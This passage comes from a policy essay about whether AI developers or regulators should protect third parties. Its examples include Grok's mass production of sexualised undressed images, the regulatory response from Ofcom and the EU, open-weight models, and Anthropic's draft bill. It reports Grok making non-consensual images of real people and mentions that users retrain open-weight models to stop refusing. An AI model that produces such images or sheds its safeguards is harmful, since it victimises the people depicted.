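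The first row is more useful because it bears on displacement. Tools for undressing people in photographs had existed for years, so anyone determined to make such images could already do so. Yet when a popular product, Grok, offered to make them in response to one short message, its output rose fourteenfold. Some of that output was harmless, and Musk's posts advertised the feature. Still, most of the people who asked Grok for these images probably would not otherwise have looked for an obscure website. For a request like the student's, a refusal by a popular tool seems to prevent a good deal of harm.

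Governments reacted within days. Fortune (2026) reported that on January 8 the European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents, and that the British prime minister suggested he was open to banning the platform. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on January 12, and the Commission opened its own two weeks later. In the United States, Grok continued operating with "limited government intervention", according to Bloomberg's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

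X restricted image creation to paying users on January 8, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later it announced that Grok's account would stop altering photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, anywhere in the world. The separate Grok chatbot would stop only in places where such images are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. In early February, Reuters found that the chatbot was still making such images. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) adds that the chatbot made them even when users said the people shown had not consented.

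British law has a gap that fits this pattern. The Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other, so Ofcom could investigate the images on X. But Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that it could not investigate illegal images the standalone chatbot made for one person in private. From February 6, a different law made it illegal to create such an image or ask for one. A student in Britain who asks a chatbot for such an image in private can therefore commit an offense, while the company that supplied it is outside the regulator's main rules.

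### Slow regulators, borders and downloaded models

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. By its October 14 update to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), nine months after the investigation began, Ofcom had reached no finding and had narrowed the case to illegal content. It must also give X a chance to respond before any final decision. These are reasonable protections for the accused, but a competitor might conclude from the case that it could make money from a permissive tool for a year before paying anything.

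X did change its product within days, long before any finding. Bad publicity and the threat of a large penalty had some effect on a famous company with offices and advertisers to lose, but they probably have much less effect on an anonymous website. On September 9, Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

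Undercutting also returns, even under a strict law, when the regulator has too few staff. New York licensed its emissions-testing garages, and some still passed cars that should have failed. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that a requirement to test frontier models before release would bind developers only as far as CAISI, the US government's testing center, could keep up with new models. That job is manageable with only about five leading developers, but checking what every property app leaves out of letters would not be.

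National borders are a second weakness. X's rule for the chatbot followed them exactly, so a person's protection depended on where the user was. Governments can still act against foreign companies indirectly. In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment providers and advertisers stop working with a site, or to make internet providers block it, though it calls blocking a significant intervention that it is unlikely to make routinely. In the landlord's case, borders help enforcement because his flat can't move. A city that requires landlords to mention the payment can enforce this whatever country the assistant comes from.

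No law can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Legislators can forbid people to make the picture, and they can act against hosting companies and app stores that supply modified models. They can also use liability law to give developers a reason to think harder before the next release, though its effect depends heavily on the details. The AI LEAD Act would not hold a developer strictly liable for harm caused by a substantial modification of its system. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would excuse the developer only if the modification was also unforeseeable. Since people routinely train open-weight models to stop refusing requests, a court might well decide that the developer should have foreseen it. The AI LEAD Act would let a developer publish a guarded model and ignore what people did to it, while the institute's bill might make the developer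 pay for the harm.

### Governments that want fewer protections

The argument that protecting third parties must fall to regulation assumes that the government wants to protect them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted a developer to remove protections. Parts of the American government have also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In 2025, Senate Republicans worked on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation and tied it to broadband funding, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* described. A milder bipartisan draft from June 2026 proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

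Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, writes that the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and that its main response to the subject had been to try to override state safety laws. Officials changed their tone remarkably after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. By December, none of the three leading federal bills would override stronger state laws, a shift that Hashim and colleagues also call remarkable. Because opinion changed this much within a year, it can also change back.

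A developer that protects third parties only when the law requires it will stop if the legislature repeals the requirement, while a developer with its own reasons can continue. Private protection can end just as quickly, after a change of owner or a quarter of poor earnings, so it isn't more reliable than law in general. But the two are unlikely to fail at the same time, which is a reason to want both.

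### How companies' own rules can prepare or delay a law

Legislators often hesitate because they don't know whether a rule would work. A developer that already follows it can give them evidence. If Claude spent a year mentioning relocation payments to landlords, Anthropic could report how often it was wrong about the law, how many landlords complained and how many stopped using Claude. A city council could use those figures to write a sensible rule. A developer that already bears the cost of a protection also has a commercial reason to lobby for a law that would make its rivals bear it too.

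Something like this has happened with catastrophic risks. Companies first published safety frameworks voluntarily. These had many weaknesses, but they gave lawmakers a model to copy, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus that laws should require developers to implement and publish such frameworks.

Private rules can also lead people to think that no law is necessary. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refuse the student, legislators who test those three may conclude that the industry has solved the problem, though undressing apps are still easy to find. X's announcement about Grok might have had the same effect if journalists hadn't kept testing the chatbot. Outsiders can't always check. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem on X went much further than Grok and that the company had blocked his organization's research into it.

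A company can also try to shape the law. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could forestall stronger regulation when Congress seemed ready to act. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

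This episode counts against trusting a careful developer to write the rules for everyone. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce, but points out that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet. The episode doesn't count against the protections in Anthropic's own products. A developer can refuse the student today and also tell legislators that its refusal is not enough, and what it tells them is more credible if it doesn't lobby for a weak law.

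### Whether a company has the authority

Some people object that private companies have no right to decide how landlords should treat tenants. Voters can't remove the people who train Claude the way they can remove a legislator. OpenAI made a version of this point in March when it warned against developers deciding morality for everyone.

The objection is sound when a company makes rules for other people. A developer has no authority to tell landlords what they may send or to force its rivals to copy it. But it has to decide what its own product will do, and that decision doesn't bind anyone else. Having the assistant write the letters without comment is as much a company decision as having it mention the payment.

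The comparison with a printer is weaker when a company has market power. If a town has only one printer, its refusal works much like a ban. A developer's refusals are therefore easier to justify when users can go elsewhere. The competitive argument treats permissive rivals as a reason not to protect third parties, but those rivals also keep one company's refusals from binding everyone. The objection that this task belongs to regulation has more force against a minimum standard agreed among all the leading developers, because a user who disagreed with it would have few alternatives. Such a standard needs some public approval, which a legislature is better placed to give.

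How the assistant protects people also matters. A refusal takes a lawful choice away from the landlord, at least until he switches to another assistant, while a remark leaves the choice with him. The landlord already owes the $4,000, so the remark doesn't rest on a private theory of justice. A critic could answer that legislators chose to make tenants claim the money, and that a developer shouldn't correct their choice. But requiring tenants to ask for a payment doesn't give landlords a right to an assistant that never mentions it.

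In the student's case, the company would mostly be applying a standard that many legislatures have already adopted. The objection is more convincing where voters are divided and no public rule exists, such as if an assistant commented on animal suffering whenever someone asked for a chicken recipe. A developer has much better reasons to leave that question to users and legislatures than to keep quiet about a debt that nobody disputes.
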